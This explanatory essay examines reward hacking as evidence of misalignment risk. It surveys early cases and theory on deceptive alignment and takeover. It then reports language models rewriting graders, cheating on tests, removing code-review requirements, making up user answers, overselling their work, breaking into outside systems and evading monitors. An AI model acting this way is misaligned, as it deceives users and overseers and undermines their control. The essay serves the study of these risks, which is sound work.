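# Reward hacking as evidence of misalignment risk in stronger AI

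## The argument from reward hacking to misaligned AI

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend. AI systems trained by reward do this often enough that researchers keep lists of cases, and many of those researchers see the lists as a warning. They argue that if simple systems already score well by cheating, more capable systems may be misaligned, meaning that they may pursue something other than what their developers or users intend, in ways that people cannot easily notice or reverse.

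The argument concerns reinforcement learning (RL), a training method that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher score. The score comes from a grader, which may be a program, another AI model or a person. What the designers want is usually hard to measure, so the grader measures a proxy, something easier to measure that tends to go along with it. Homework marks are a proxy for learning, and a student who copies a classmate's answers hacks that proxy by earning marks without learning. Many researchers call reward hacking "specification gaming".

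### A boat, a block and a robot hand

The best-known case is a boat-racing agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). OpenAI trained the agent on the video game CoastRunners, which gives points for hitting targets along the route but not for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Instead, the agent learned to circle in an isolated lagoon and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

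*Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes several of the about 60 such cases that researchers at the AI company DeepMind had gathered by then. In one, the designers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, so they rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block upside down, which also raises the bottom face and is much easier than stacking. In another, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, and its score depended on human judgements of what a camera showed. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it looked to the human evaluator as if it had grasped the object.

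The robot hand shows that reward hacking can still occur when people judge the result, an obvious alternative to the crude formulas used for the boat and the block. People rewarded the hand for appearing to grasp the object. However, the collection can't show how often RL goes wrong, because contributors chose the examples for being failures.

### The inference to a general problem

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, drew the larger conclusion before DeepMind's list existed. They noted that hacks had turned up in settings with little in common. An evolutionary algorithm with the task of producing a timekeeping circuit produced a radio that picked up signals from a nearby PC. RL agents won video games by exploiting glitches. When the same kind of failure appears across so many domains, they reasoned, hacking "may be a deep and general problem", and they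 expected it to become more common as agents and environments grow more complex. They named six sources:

- Partially observed goals: an agent sees the world through imperfect sensors, so designers end up rewarding what it sees, and a cleaning robot can earn full marks by closing its eyes.
- Complicated systems: the more complex an agent and the more strategies it has, the likelier it is that one of them exploits a flaw, much as longer programs have more bugs.
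- Abstract rewards: scoring a concept such as "task done well" takes a learned model, and some inputs fool learned models.
- Goodhart's law: a measure that normally tracks success stops tracking it under strong optimization, as when a robot paid by cleaning supplies used pours bleach down the drain.
- Feedback loops: part of the score feeds on itself, as when an advertising system shows popular ads in larger type and so makes them more popular.
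- Environmental embedding: some physical device has to compute the score, and a capable enough agent could interfere with it.

Interfering with the device is reward tampering, which means changing the scoring process to get a higher score. The boat exploited a gap between earning points and racing, without changing how the game scored it.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" openly presented its forecast about complexity as an extrapolation. It said that such problems might not occur in the simple systems of 2016, or that developers might correct them during ordinary testing. A badly designed advertising loop, for example, costs some revenue until somebody replaces it. The paper forecast worse problems for agents with more complicated rewards, longer tasks and direct control over things in the world, because their mistakes can do harm before anyone corrects them.

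### Why a better optimizer can do worse

Reward hacking may not fade as systems get better at their tasks. Krakovna and colleagues explain that even if the score departs only slightly from what the designers want, a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate solution that exploits the difference, while a poorer algorithm never finds that solution and settles for something closer to the intended one.

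An invented example shows the mechanism. A boat has three possible plans. Each has a proxy score and a true value to the designers, but the training process has access only to the proxy score.

| Plan | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Careful race | 100 | 100 |
| Sloppy race | 60 | 60 |
| Endless loop | 120 | 0 |

A weak searcher finds only the two races, which score 100 and 60, and picks the careful race, as the designers wanted. A stronger searcher also finds the loop, which scores 120, and picks that. Both searchers use the same proxy and pick the option with the highest score, but the stronger searcher's choice scores a fifth higher and has a true value of zero instead of 100.

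Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) generalize this in their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. If *r\** is the true objective and *r̃* is the proxy, the proxy is misspecified when it fails to rank outcomes in the same order as *r\**, and the gap between them is Δ = *r\** − *r̃*. In the boat example, Δ is 0 for each race and −120 for the loop. Because the proxy is perfect over the two races, any amount of testing with the weak searcher would have confirmed it, and the designers would have learned nothing about the stronger searcher.

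The example proves only that more capability can hurt. If we add a fourth plan, a faster race worth 130 on both counts, a searcher strong enough to find all four does better than any weaker one. Krakovna and colleagues also allow for this, citing move 37, the play by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that surprised human experts and was pivotal in its game. Whether people welcome the unexpected solutions that powerful search finds depends on how well the score captures the goal. Only measurement can settle whether real training looks more like the table with three plans or the one with four.

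### From cheating to misaligned goals

A boat that circles in a lagoon is harmless, so arguing from it to dangerous AI takes a further step. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) sets out that step in the most detail. It considers a large model that is pretrained on a large amount of data and then trained with RL on human feedback, and it assumes that the model ends up far more capable than the models of 2022.

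Such a model would need situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, including how its developers train it and which behaviour its supervisors are looking for. This knowledge is useful for honest work, but it also lets a model behave well most of the time and exploit the grader only where it predicts that nobody will notice. Penalizing the hacks that supervisors catch then becomes an unreliable way to stop hacking, because the hacks they miss still earn reward and they can't easily tell a model that has improved from one that hacks more subtly.

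They then turn from behaviour to goals. They suppose that training tends to instil whatever goals correlate most consistently with reward, and they describe three ways a bad goal could correlate with it. First, graders may err in the same direction across many tasks. If people keep rewarding answers that merely sound right, a model may learn to be convincing rather than truthful. Second, a model may learn to pursue the feedback itself, such as the score its supervisor records. Third, a goal may correlate with reward by accident, as gathering resources does in many tasks.

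Goals learned in these ways could carry over to situations unlike training. Ngo and colleagues point to an experiment in which an agent earned reward for opening boxes and needed one key for each box. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them always helped. When the experimenters made keys plentiful, the agent kept competently collecting keys it had no use for. The agent was not reward hacking, because the reward was correctly specified. Misaligned goals can therefore arise without reward hacking, and finding no hacking in a system would not rule them out.

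The worst case the paper describes is deceptive alignment. A model with a long-range misaligned goal and some understanding of its training would have reason to score well, because people trust and deploy high-scoring models and training changes them less. It would behave as its developers wish until behaving otherwise served its goal better, so high scores would not be evidence of good goals. The paper presents this as reasoning about things that nobody had yet cleanly observed, and calls for caution for that reason.

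### The argument in its current form

In November 2026 Paul Christiano, a co-author of the 2016 paper and a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, told an audience in Toronto that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursuing their own goals make the important decisions and no person or government can stop them. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes him putting the chance at "something like a coin flip" over three years if development continues as fast as possible. Field (2026), in *'Sock puppets'*, a report for Forbes Australia, links the warning to training that gives models an incentive to get a high score instead of teaching them to help people, and models are learning to game the grading. In Patel's summary of an interview with Christiano (2026), better graders help for the next few generations of models, but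 no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described how reward hacking could lead to an AI takeover. In his scenario, developers train against each hack they discover, so hacking becomes rarer, but the remaining hacks are more serious and harder to detect. Models come to pursue a high score, or something close to it, in all kinds of settings, while companies give them larger jobs, such as building the next model. Eventually, seizing control becomes the most reliable way to secure the score. Greenblatt put the probability of an AI takeover by 2040, by any path, at 35 to 40 percent.

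Greenblatt's host, Dwarkesh Patel, accepted that hacking could do great damage but still did not think takeover very likely. Patel also asked why punishing the hacks that people find would not teach models to behave better in general. Greenblatt replied that it does to some extent, but that the outcome depends on how this effect compares with the effect of all the hacks that went undetected and earned reward. Nobody in the exchange claimed to know how the two compare.

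Evidence can bear on three claims in this argument. The first is that hacking persists in modern systems, including the language models that people now use for real work. If it occurred only in small agents in simulators, the other two claims would hardly matter. The second is that hacking worsens with capability, as the stronger searcher in the invented example suggests it might. The third is that hacking spreads to other misconduct, so that a model rewarded for cheating on its tasks becomes readier to deceive people or undermine their control elsewhere. The first two claims could be true without the third. Models might cheat on programming tests for years, and more cleverly each year, without becoming any more dangerous in other settings. Their unreliable work would be an expensive problem, but it would be a poor basis for predicting a takeover.

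### The objection from designers' mistakes

A sceptic can accept every case in DeepMind's collection and still deny that any of them is evidence about misalignment. On this view, each hack is one designer's mistake. The designers should have rewarded the boat for finishing, and required the red block to be the right way up and in line with the blue one. The agent did what it was rewarded for, so its behaviour reveals a fault in the score and nothing about the agent's goals. DeepMind's researchers concede part of this. They attribute the hacks to how the task was specified, and they remark that a hack is a good sign for someone who is only testing learning algorithms.

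Amodei and colleagues anticipated the charge of carelessness. They replied that bad scores have general causes, such as goals that an agent can only partly observe, which make the right score hard for anybody to choose. In their survey, Wang and colleagues make a newer version of this argument. Any grader reduces many qualities that people care about to a single score, so very different behaviours can earn the same score, as when a flawed grader rates a valid proof and a fabricated argument equally. The reply succeeds on this point. Each known hack has a patch, and a second camera might well have exposed the robot hand, but a designer has to think of the patch before the model learns to exploit the gap.

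The reply does not address the other half of the objection. The difficulty of writing good scores does not show that an agent trained on a bad score wants the score. Amodei and colleagues described the learning system as something that "would like to find any way" to exploit its reward, which assumes that the system wants the reward, the point in dispute.

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues against that assumption. Turner describes reward as only a signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. Rewarding a robot for putting litter in a bin strengthens its habits of finding and carrying litter, but the robot need not come to care about the reward. Similarly, evolution selected humans for genetic fitness without making it their main aim. Turner proposes testing whether an agent would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward.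 The circling boat could be pursuing either points or targets. The two always come together in the ordinary game, so we can't tell from its high score which one it is pursuing.

Turner's argument is weaker for the systems that now matter most, language models trained with RL. He accepts that if an agent is already thinking about reward when it receives it, training will strengthen those thoughts, and he had not yet analysed what happens when RL starts from a language model, whose training data includes a great deal about rewards and graders. The case made by Ngo and colleagues also doesn't depend on a model wanting reward. A model that has learned to be convincing at the expense of truth is misaligned whether or not it cares about its score. Turner does refute the inference that a model trained on reward must want reward. To show that a model has acquired a bad goal, researchers have to look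 beyond the hack itself to what the model does when cheating earns it nothing.

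## Reward hacking found in tests and real use of language models

The agents in DeepMind's collection were small and specialised, but the language models people now use for real work also reward hack. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) is an early, detailed account from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do on their own. METR noticed that the newest models were getting impossibly high scores on some of its programming and AI research tasks.

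### METR's tests of o3

Most of METR's examples come from o3, an OpenAI model. One task asked o3 to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the grader timed the program and compared its output with a known correct answer. o3's program found the answer the grader had already computed and returned it without doing any of the work. It also switched off the step that let the grader measure the real running time, so the program seemed almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that the grader's comparison always came out true. In a third, it replaced the code that checked its solutions with code that always reported a perfect score.

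This is reward tampering, which Amodei and colleagues warned about in 2016. The high scores brought o3 no reward, because METR was only testing the model. METR infers that o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating was rewarded, and kept cheating in tests that resemble training.

METR searched for hacks in two ways. On RE-Bench, its set of AI research tasks, staff read the runs with suspiciously high scores. When they found a hack, they read every run of that kind of task and found many more, because failed hacks don't produce high scores. HCAST includes many pass-or-fail tasks, where a high score is weak evidence of hacking, so METR had another model flag suspicious runs and people checked those. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an older model, it found five hacks in total, but only two were caught by both methods, so its counts are probably too low.

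By those counts, o3's rate of hacking varied widely between tasks. It hacked in 0.7 percent of HCAST runs and about 30 percent of RE-Bench runs, and on one RE-Bench task it eventually hacked in every run. METR suggests that RE-Bench made hacking easier by letting the model read the whole scoring function, which may also have given it the idea. Another possible reason is that the RE-Bench tasks are harder.

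### Whether o3 knew that the hacks were unwanted

The boat-racing agent had no concept of a race, so it could not have known it was cheating. METR argues that language models are different because they can describe what their designers want. After o3 planned the graphics-chip hack, METR asked whether the plan adhered to the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" 10 times out of 10. But on some other tasks, it reliably answered that its hacks were what the user wanted.

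METR also tried telling o3 not to cheat. It chose a task that asks for a faster version of a training script, ran each wording of the instructions 20 times, and counted how often the model's first reply contained a plan to hack. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, reprints the results, given here with the added instructions shortened:

| Added instruction | Replies with a plan to hack |
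|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| Take no shortcuts, because Alzheimer's researchers will use the result | 70% |

With 20 runs per wording, the difference between 80 and 70 percent is two runs. Both that drop and the rise to 95 percent could easily be chance, so the test is too small to show whether any wording helped a little. But o3 planned to hack most of the time even after a plain request not to.

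Answering "no" after the fact shows that o3 could recognise the plan as unwanted when asked, but it may not have considered the question while planning. METR also acknowledges that models may treat its tasks as a game in which unconventional solutions are part of the challenge. People who did the same tasks could earn more by scoring higher, yet METR knows of only one who hacked as the models did. But people have easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, which METR occasionally saw.

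### Five newer models on cyber tasks

Newer models still cheat. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes tests it ran in which models had to break into simulated computer systems to find a hidden string of characters. Each task had rules about what the model was allowed to attack. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or broke a rule to take a shortcut. No prompt asked the models to do this.

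*Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models tested by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) cheated in some of their 475 runs each, at rates from 7.8 percent for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target and probed the test software for answers. In one test that AISI had accidentally made unsolvable, a model tried so persistently to get into the institute's testing infrastructure that it set off a security alert. AISI treats the rates as lower bounds because it used another model to find the cheating, and that model may have missed some.

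When AISI asked the models about their conduct afterwards, the models did not reliably acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. o3, by contrast, admitted its cheating ten times in a row. The newer models may be less candid, but their cases may also be less clear. When a task requires breaking into computers, a model can more easily be confused about which ones it is allowed to attack, and AISI accepts that some models may have genuinely misunderstood.

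Better evidence comes from the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. In some runs the model considered whether a step would be cheating and then took it anyway, so it had not simply overlooked the rule. In many other runs the chain of thought did not discuss the cheating, so it can't show what the model understood.

### Real coding sessions

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, looked for similar behaviour outside tests. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (August 2026) covers 8,600 sessions in which people used coding agents (language models that edit and run code on their own). Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public dataset, and the rest from Transluce's own work. Nobody was scoring these sessions, so Transluce checked for two behaviours that resemble hacking. "Overselling" means giving the user a better picture of the work than the evidence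 supports, and "monitor evasion" means weakening a test or review of the work without the user's permission.

Transluce called a case severe if it was flagrant or consequential. Flagrant cases were blatant and persistent, or contained evidence of malicious intent. Consequential cases did significant damage or created a significant risk, for example by sending unreviewed code into production. Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8 percent.

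In one severe case, a project's settings required another person to approve any change to the main version of the code. The agent removed that requirement, merged its own change and then restored the requirement. In another, the agent was supposed to interview the user about design decisions, but the tool for asking questions was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent made up the user's choices and recorded them as decisions for other agents to follow. The user then asked where the answers had come from.

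A language model judged the sessions, and a second model tried to refute every verdict of "severe". The rates still depend heavily on who was in the sample. One user accounted for almost half of the severe monitor evasion, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules. Many sessions had no test or review to evade, so the rate among sessions that had one must be higher than 1.9 percent.

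Transluce started from *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), a Redwood Research essay by Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt describes "apparent-success-seeking", in which a model tries to appear successful, possibly at the expense of actually succeeding. He had mostly used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and found that they often oversold their work, left out problems and stopped early while claiming to have finished. He once had a model set up some new computers with an existing script. The script produced errors, but the model reported only that the task was done. When he later asked about the faulty machines, it acknowledged that the script had failed.

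Greenblatt attributes this behaviour to training that rewards it on tasks where the grader can't easily check the result. That is close to reward-seeking, in which a model chooses its behaviour according to what it believes its grader rewards. But he suspects that most of it comes from a jumble of learned habits, and he does not think it reflects coherent misaligned goals or deliberate sabotage. He also says that his own use is unusual, because he gives models very hard tasks and lets them run for a long time without supervision. He expects much less trouble in ordinary programming with a person closely involved. He saw about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought that something like it would very likely persist on tasks that are very hard to check.

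### Break-ins during cybersecurity tests

In July 2026, during internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, several models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a main cause was that the models were trying to cheat on their tasks by finding solutions online. Some of them also stopped working on their own tasks and pursued whatever seemed useful to the group.

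Anthropic has assessed four incidents involving its own Claude models in cybersecurity tests. The instructions stated that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected, and it gained access to real outside systems. Anthropic blames recklessness and biased reasoning in the models. It says they were willing to continue the task even when that could cause harm, and that they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The company found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempts to evade oversight.

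In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that it was in a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from various points with altered evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did not meaningfully change its behavior, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic's first report had relied on such chain-of-thought statements and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The company now thinks it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what it wrote.

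The finding that Claude had no further goals needs some of the same caution. It comes from the company that makes the models, although METR has agreed to investigate independently. It does not cover a separate incident with Mythos 5 that AISI reported, and it can't be extended to OpenAI's models, some of which did drift away from their tasks. If the finding is right, a model can do serious damage while trying only to finish its task. That is misalignment, since nobody intended the break-ins, but it is far from the deceptive, long-range goals that Ngo and colleagues describe as the worst case.

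### Loopholes, misreadings and selected cases

METR's rates of reward hacking can't be carried over to real work, where the opportunities are different and usually less obvious. In METR's tests, o3 hacked far more often where it could read the scoring code. This partly supports the objection that the tasks contain loopholes that no real job has, such as access to the clock that times the work. But the result doesn't show that hacking is confined to the laboratory, because ordinary software projects also have checks that an agent can reach. In one session that Transluce studied, the agent could either fix a set of errors or switch off the check that reported them, and it switched off the check across two folders of files.

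Misreading the instructions is a better explanation for some cases. In one of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Many counts of cheating can't separate such cases from knowing violations. The US standards agency NIST, for example, defines cheating by what the evaluator intended and does not try to establish whether the model understood that intention.

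Misreading does not explain o3's behaviour on the training-script task, where *Do not cheat* made no difference. *Reproducing METR's RE-Bench reward hacking results*, a small replication, found that o3 hacked in 10 runs out of 10. Telling it that it could not copy the reference model, which was the obvious hack, did not reduce the hacking. Adding that any attempt at cheating would lead to disqualification cut it to 3 runs out of 10. That warning did not explain what counted as cheating, so it could work only if o3 could already tell. The evidence is modest, with ten runs per wording and a language model as the only judge, but it suggests that o3 responded more to the penalty than to the instruction.

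The remaining objection is that people who search for bad cases will find them, and that vivid examples then make hacking seem more common than it is. This is a fair criticism of Greenblatt's anecdotes and the break-ins. After finding its four incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, many from settings unlike those tests, and found no others as severe. But several of the other studies counted all the runs, not only the bad ones. Hamin and Edelman, of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its past tests in 2025. They found that models had solved the task by cheating in at least 0.1 to 4.8 percent of runs, depending on the test and the kind of cheating. Those figures leave out failed attempts, which AISI's include, so the two sets of rates are not comparable. In both sets, most runs were probably honest, but cheating at these rates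 matters when models do millions of tasks.

Searches can also miss bad cases. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. With that reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about half. Counts that rely on such monitors will tend to miss misconduct when the model gives a convincing excuse, and more capable models may be better at producing such excuses.

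## Comparisons of weaker and stronger models

More capable models might reward hack more often, or their hacks might be more elaborate and so harder to notice. Researchers have mostly measured how often models hack, and their results conflict.

### Sudden drops in small agents

In an early systematic comparison, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained small agents on nine flawed proxy rewards across four simulations: road traffic, a city's COVID policy, insulin doses for a diabetic patient and the video game Riverraid. They then measured the true reward, meaning how well the agents did what the designers wanted. They varied capability mainly by changing the size of the agent's neural network, by a factor of between a hundred and ten thousand. In some simulations they also varied how long the agent trained, how finely it could control its actions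 or how accurately it could observe its surroundings.

In one traffic simulation, the goal was short commutes, but the networks were rewarded for average speed. Smaller networks learned to let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger networks stopped the car before it could merge. The many cars already on the highway then drove faster, so average speed rose, but the average commute got much longer because the stopped car was stuck.

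As capability increased, the true reward fell for five of the nine proxies. For four of those five it fell suddenly, when the agent switched to a different strategy, so a developer extrapolating from smaller networks would have had little warning. The true reward did not fall for the remaining four proxies. For example, in one version of Riverraid, the proxy rewarded an agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks typically flew better and scored more points in the ordinary game too. Real training can therefore look like either version of the invented boat example. We can't infer from the five-to-four split which is more common, because Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be flawed.

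### When no honest solution exists

Comparisons of language models depend heavily on what counts as hacking. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in standard programming tasks to contradict the written instructions. For example, a test might require a function to return 3 when the instructions implied 2. They told models to follow the instructions and to stop and report any flawed test. A solution that followed the instructions could not pass, so they counted every pass as cheating.

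Stronger models generally cheated more. GPT-5, the most capable model tested, cheated on 76 percent of tasks from real software projects when one test was wrong. Claude models were an exception, since Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Sonnet 3.7. Rogero cites a later comparison by the coding company Cursor, which also found more hacking in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. In each comparison the exception was one company's models, which suggests that each developer's training matters as well as capability.

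Cheating rates also depend on the wording of the instructions. On a set of shorter problems, GPT-5 cheated 92 percent of the time under a loosely worded prompt and 1 percent under the strictest one. o3 still cheated on a third of the problems under the strictest prompt.

### Capability and reinforcement learning

Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, left an honest route open. Thirteen models worked through jobs such as cleaning data or speeding up a program. They could also take shortcuts, such as copying answers from a file meant for the grader or inventing the results of a step they had skipped. Each job had a standard version and a hard version. These are the results for seven of the models:

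| Model | Task success | Hacking, standard tasks | Hacking, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| o1 | 86.7% | 6.8% | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86.2% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 79.5% | 0.9% | 4.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |

A model's success rate on the tasks is a poor predictor of how often it hacks. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 succeeded about equally often, but o3 hacked in more than a tenth of its standard runs and Opus 4.5 hacked in none. The type of training is a better predictor. DeepSeek built V3 and R1-Zero on the same base model, but V3's later training relied mainly on imitating examples, while R1-Zero's relied on RL. R1-Zero hacked more than twenty times as often as V3. Thaman cautions that their training also differed in other ways, so comparing them doesn't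 isolate the effect of RL.

*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) adds four more such comparisons, using a second benchmark. The benchmark has eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording an invalid sale. Each comparison pairs a model with a reasoning model that the same developer made from it through RL training. The reasoning model hacked more in all four pairs, by between 32 and 170 percent in relative terms.

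RL also makes models more capable, so these comparisons don't fully separate the effect of RL from the effect of capability. Some of the models without RL could not get far enough in the more complicated settings to hack. A cleaner test keeps the model the same and changes only how much it reasons before acting. All six models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this way hacked more with high reasoning effort than with low, but for three of them the error bars overlapped. Every model also had at least one setting where more reasoning reduced hacking. More reasoning seems to raise the hacking rate a little, but much less reliably than RL training does.

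### A benchmark with the opposite result

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found in *SpecBench* that weaker models reward hacked more. They asked coding agents to build whole programs, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked each feature separately. Hidden tests checked that the features worked together, which the instructions also required. The researchers measured hacking as the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones. One database program, for example, passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models failed more of the hidden ones.

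However, a gap can arise without cheating. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Much more often, the agent had built features that worked alone but failed in combination, a mistake an honest programmer could also make. SpecBench is therefore good evidence that visible tests overstate the quality of weak models' work, but it provides only limited evidence about which models are more inclined to cheat.

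One of the rare exploits closely resembles the invented boat example. An agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. A search procedure produced several versions and chose among them by their scores on the visible tests. One version was a real compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. The procedure instead chose a 2,900-line table of memorised answers, which passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

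### Why the benchmarks disagree

Two effects of capability explain much of the disagreement. A more capable model can find hacks that a weaker one would miss, but it can also solve more tasks honestly, so it has less need to hack. *ImpossibleBench* removes the second effect because its tasks have no honest solutions, and stronger models generally cheat more on them. *SpecBench* tasks have honest solutions that are difficult to reach, and stronger models come closer to them. Thaman's tasks allow both effects, which may be one reason success and hacking are so loosely related there.

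The methods of detection differ too. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) notes that human inspectors and AI judges can both be unreliable, so its tasks contain planted hacks that software can detect automatically. When Zhong and colleagues asked two Claude models to look for cheating in runs already known to be cheats, the models caught only 42 to 65 percent of those from real software projects. Plausible excuses, such as a need to support older versions of the software, misled the models in some runs, much as Mythos 5's reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor.

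### Harder tasks

The hard versions of Thaman's tasks have more data, tighter limits and added decoys, but the same shortcuts. A typical honest solution takes 23 steps instead of 12. All thirteen models hacked more on the hard versions. For the two Claude models that never hacked on the easier versions, the increase is too small to be statistically significant by itself, but an increase in all thirteen models is very unlikely to be due to chance.

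According to Rogero, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 also found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in about 80 percent of its attempts at tasks in an early version of MirrorCode, a set of difficult programming tasks. Thaman had measured no hacking by its predecessor, Opus 4.5, on standard tasks. Because both the models and the tests differ, the comparison can't measure the effect of difficulty, but it does show that finding no hacking on easy tasks guarantees little about harder ones.

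ImpossibleBench is an apparent exception, because models cheated more on the altered versions of easier tasks. Zhong and colleagues suggest that cheating on a hard task may itself require a good understanding of the code. The altered tests also made every task impossible, so models had no less reason to cheat on the easier ones.

Task difficulty matters for the forecast because people tend to give stronger models harder work. A new model might hack less than its predecessor on every task that both attempt, but still hack as often in practice because its users now give it tasks at the limit of its ability.

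### More elaborate hacks

In June 2026 METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its time horizon tasks, which measure how long a task a model can complete, more often than any other public model METR had run with the same setup. METR did not consider the results a robust measure of Sol's capabilities. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

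Rogero concludes from such cases that more capable models hack in more sophisticated ways, but leaves open whether they hack more often. In another case Rogero cites, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, found the encrypted answers online and decoded them. Anthropic documented two successes and sixteen failures. These hacks take far more skill than driving a boat in circles in a lagoon, and a weak model could not have carried them out even if it had tried.

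The trend toward more complex hacks in stronger models is plausible, but it rests on selected cases. Newer models also have tools and internet access that the boat-racing agent never had, so some of the added complexity comes from their environment. ImpossibleBench is a more controlled comparison, and its results differed by developer. GPT-5 and o3 used a wide range of tricks. In one run, GPT-5 created a value that counted as equal to any text, so that contradictory tests would all pass. Claude models, including the strong Opus 4.1, mostly edited the tests, so a model capable of elaborate hacks won't necessarily use them.

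### Low rates in the newest models

The figures least favourable to the forecast come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026. Gray Swan sells AI security services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. The tracker's reward-hacking test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, Faisal (2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

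Gray Swan gives the rates for the GPT-6.2 and Gemini 4 models below. The other rates come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
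| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

A sceptic can reasonably say that these results refute the forecast by Amodei and colleagues that hacking would become more common as agents grew more complex. Some of the most capable models available hardly hack at all, even though the scenarios clearly contain loopholes, which Gemini 3.8 Flash exploited in most of its runs. The simple version of the forecast, in which a stronger model must hack more, is therefore false. Developers appear to have a great deal of control over how often their models cheat on tasks like these.

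Whether the low rates will carry over to other tasks depends on what caused them. Training may have made the models more honest in general, or it may have only removed the kinds of hacking that developers already know about. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which prevents developers from training on those exact tasks but not on similar ones. The models may also find ordinary tasks easy enough to do honestly. If so, Thaman's results suggest that some hacking would return on harder versions.

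A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) used a task on which Claude models often cheated and added a line saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57 to 53 percent. In some other runs, Fable 5.2 misreported the numbers in its own code so convincingly that peralice at first suspected the grader of raising false alarms.

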